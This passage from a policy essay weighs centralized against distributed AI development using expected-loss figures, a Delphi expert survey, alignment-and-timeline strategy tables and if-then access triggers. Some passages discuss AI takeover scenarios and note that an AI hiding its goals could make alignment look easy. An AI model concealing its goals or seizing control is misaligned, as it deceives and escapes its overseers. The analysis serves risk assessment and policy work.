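Centralizing can still be the better choice at a high $w$ if dictatorship is unlikely. A rough calculation, which 80,000 Hours calls very uncertain, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over the next century below 1%, partly because other people would resist it. The economist Bryan Caplan has put the chance that a totalitarian world government arises in the next thousand years and lasts for at least another thousand at 5%. If both dictatorship figures in the example were a tenth as large, the choice would flip at a $w$ of about 9 instead of 0.91. But the published estimates are for regimes that last for many centuries, and counting shorter regimes as "lasting" would raise the probabilities and lower $w$.

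Both numbers therefore need the same definition of catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that concentrated power isn't enough to establish one. Someone also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why courts, elections or other corrections fail. A monopoly that is only a nuisance shouldn't count toward the 15%.

Estimating how bad the other catastrophes would be takes the same care. Suppose a typical misuse catastrophe would be a pandemic that civilization survived, half as bad as losing control of AI. With $w$ still at 0.8, the expected loss would be 21 for centralizing and 19.2 for distributing, so distributing would become the better option.

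Losing control of AI might not be as bad as extinction either. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that a person who took over the world might well be worse than an AI that did. Evolution often rewarded selfishness in people, whereas developers train AI to be honest and kind and can watch it much more closely than any society watches people. A person willing to take over the world is also more likely than average to be vengeful or sadistic. If Davidson is right, $w$ should be above 1 when the comparison is with loss of control.

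Davidson admits that an AI system would take over only if its training had partly failed, so today's polite chatbots may be a poor guide to such a system. Future systems will also spend more of their training on automated tasks that reward results, and may end up pursuing goals that people find worthless. Davidson still leans toward thinking that an AI could be disobedient and yet have fairly good values. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, an online discussion of the essay, recalls that several people who had considered the question before concluded the opposite.

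Neither side has much evidence. One reason to think human takeover is less bad than AI takeover is that people under a dictator have some chance of recovery, and they have none if an AI system kills them. That reason is weaker if the dictator uses AI to make the regime permanent.

### What 272 experts can say about the probabilities

The closest thing to survey evidence is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 study of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. In three rounds between September and November 2025, they estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. They did this for a world that added no new safeguards against AI risks and for one that made practical, cost-effective efforts. Three of the risks roughly match those in the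 example:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |

The panel rated misuse and power centralization about equally severe, with average scores of 3.49 and 3.47 out of 5. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, these two ranked first and second, with 26.8% and 23.5%. This is some evidence against a policy that ignores either threat. The panel also expected practical safeguards to reduce each of the three risks by very roughly two-fifths to a half, although the experts may have had quite different safeguards in mind.

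But a government can't use the study to decide whether to centralize. That choice depends entirely on how the risks would change with the number of developers, which the study didn't examine. If the risk of catastrophe from power centralization is 18%, a merger could add 11 percentage points to it, or only one.

The 18% is also not the probability of a dictatorship, because the study's "catastrophic" level covered several kinds of harm, including more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion and authoritarian lock-in. An expert who expected AI to make a few companies rich and wreck a large industry could have given a high figure without expecting anyone to seize power. The study acknowledges that authoritarian lock-in may belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths. It therefore provides little evidence about $w$, and its 2030 horizon leaves out most of the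 harm a lasting dictatorship would do.

The experts may also have been too worried. Some volunteered for the study, and each estimated probabilities only for risks they said they knew about, so the three rows come from partly different groups. According to the study, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Adding the rows together would further overstate the risk, because one disaster could fall under several of them.

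A more useful survey would ask the same people about the same outcomes under both arrangements, with permanent dictatorship as a separate outcome. Their answers would still be guesses, but readers could use them to compare the two arrangements directly.

### Improving whichever arrangement arises

One response to this uncertainty is to make either arrangement safer rather than argue about the number of developers. Forethought prefers this approach, although it leans against centralizing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* takes a similar approach to just one arrangement, in which the US government already controls the only project. It warns that a careless or insecure project might damage national security more than leaving AI to private companies would.

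This is sensible because people can make even a large improvement without agreeing on $w$. If good audits cut the risk of dictatorship by a third under both options, the expected losses at $w=0.8$ would fall from 22.0 to 18.0 for centralizing and from 23.2 to about 22.1 for distributing.

The objection is that such improvements can favor one option, and some may not last. The same audits reduce the expected loss from centralizing more than the loss from distributing, because centralizing has more dictatorship risk to remove. They therefore raise the value of $w$ above which distributing is better from 0.91 to about 1.36. Without audits, officials who set $w$ at 1 would distribute, with an expected loss of 24 compared with 25 for centralizing. With audits they would centralize, with an expected loss of 20 compared with 22.7 for distributing. If the project's leaders then abandoned the audits,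 the loss would go back up to 25, and the officials would be stuck with the option they would have rejected without audits.

The best improvements are therefore those that would survive a bad government or project leader, such as masks already in people's homes and published methods for detecting secret loyalties. An oversight board would not qualify if the president could dismiss it.

### Matching the policy to alignment difficulty and timelines

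Another response is to choose according to the technical situation. Researchers at Convergence Analysis, an AI policy group, compare three strategies:

- Cooperative development: several developers work under national and international rules and give priority to defensive technology.
- Strategic advantage: the United States or a group of allies takes over its leading laboratories, or comes close to doing so, and tries to reach powerful AI first.
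- A global moratorium: countries jointly slow or stop the development of AI above a certain level.

They judge these by how hard it is to align AI (to make it reliably do what people intend) and by how long it will be until AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task. Their preferences are roughly as follows:

| Time until such AI | Easy to align | Moderately hard | Very hard |
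|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with stricter oversight, or strategic advantage | Moratorium, at least if under about 10 years |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

If time is extremely short, they think a moratorium becomes more attractive even when alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

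Cooperative development needs time because regulation, treaties and defenses take years. A central project can act faster and devote as much effort to safety as it likes, but this is little use if nobody knows how to make the AI safe. When alignment is close to impossible, it hardly matters who builds the AI first. The worked example should therefore also consider not building AI yet, since it compares only ways of building it.

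The main difficulty is that nobody knows which cell of the table describes the world. The analysis allows for timelines from about 3 to more than 30 years, and for alignment that is anywhere from trivial to impossible. An AI system that was hiding its goals could make alignment look easy when it was hard, which would push a government toward seeking strategic advantage when a moratorium was most necessary.

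The policy can also change the situation it was chosen for. If a government takes over its AI laboratories because it thinks time is short, its rivals may speed up, leaving even less time. The researchers say that pursuing strategic advantage too early could start an arms race without securing any advantage.

The table doesn't remove the need for $w$ either. It applies to a reader who starts out roughly indifferent between the three strategies, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They consider strategic advantage the riskiest in itself, partly because it concentrates so much power. Somebody who thinks a permanent dictatorship is worse than extinction should need a much stronger reason to choose that strategy than somebody who thinks dictatorship is half as bad as extinction.

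When the situation is unclear, the researchers favor cooperative development as the default, provided it can work, partly because it keeps other options open. A government with several regulated developers can still merge them or join a moratorium later, but an arms race is hard to call off, and moving from a moratorium to strategic advantage seems infeasible to them.

### Setting triggers for tightening or loosening access

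People who disagree about how dangerous AI is now may still agree on what to do if it becomes more dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments based on this idea, in which a developer or government agrees in advance to adopt particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. Its first edition found capability thresholds in every policy it examined.

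Governments could decide in advance what evidence would lead them to widen or restrict access to AI. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, recommended a version of this approach for models with open weights. Officials would collect evidence about the risks, compare it with set thresholds and act when the evidence crossed one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, with developers releasing a model more widely as they demonstrate that it is safe.

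Triggers can either widen or tighten access. In the worked example, at $w=0.8$, distributing has a total loss 1.2 points higher than centralizing. If masks, air filters and software repairs cut the misuse risk under distribution from 8% to below 6.8%, distributing would become the better option. No official can measure a 6.8% risk, so a trigger in practice has to depend on something observable. Access could widen once a certain share of essential workers had respirators, and tighten if a trial showed that a model helped beginners make a pathogen.

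The objection is that whoever sets a trigger can move it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds. The institute has long called for aggressive action, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also finds that commitments have sometimes become weaker without clear justification and that companies keep discretion at key decision points. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) adds that some frameworks lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A company under pressure from a competitor can easily reinterpret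 a commitment that has none of these.

A trigger can also loosen over time without anyone breaking a promise. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss after concluding that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this standard a moving target, and reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. If each new release may be 5% more dangerous than the last, ten releases can raise the danger by 63% even though each one passes the test. A fixed threshold avoids this, but it may stop a careful developer from releasing a model when others have already released something similar.

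Government triggers have gaps too. The NTIA said the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Its *Policy Approaches* warns that the risks will persist whatever the United States does if other countries with capable developers don't restrict open weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects to the federal testing program's exemption for open-weight models, for which a late trigger does the most harm.

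The French developer Mistral, which publishes its weights and received a failing grade from the institute, told Axios that a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else is also a risk. Mistral has an obvious interest in saying so, but a policy whose only triggers concern hacking and pathogens would tend to tighten access as models improved, and would never address the growing power of those who still had access. The policy therefore also needs triggers for concentration of power. For example, if a company's best internal model got more than six months ahead of anything the public could use, the law could require the company to admit independent inspectors and give courts and legislators comparable AI.

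Legislators could write the triggers for tightening and loosening access into law, have someone other than the developers measure whether they have been met, and require a public vote to change them. They should treat tightening and loosening differently. Fairly weak evidence can be enough to tighten access to a hosted model, because a government can lift an unnecessary restriction the next day. Loosening should happen in stages, starting with more users on the developer's own servers and ending with the release of the weights.
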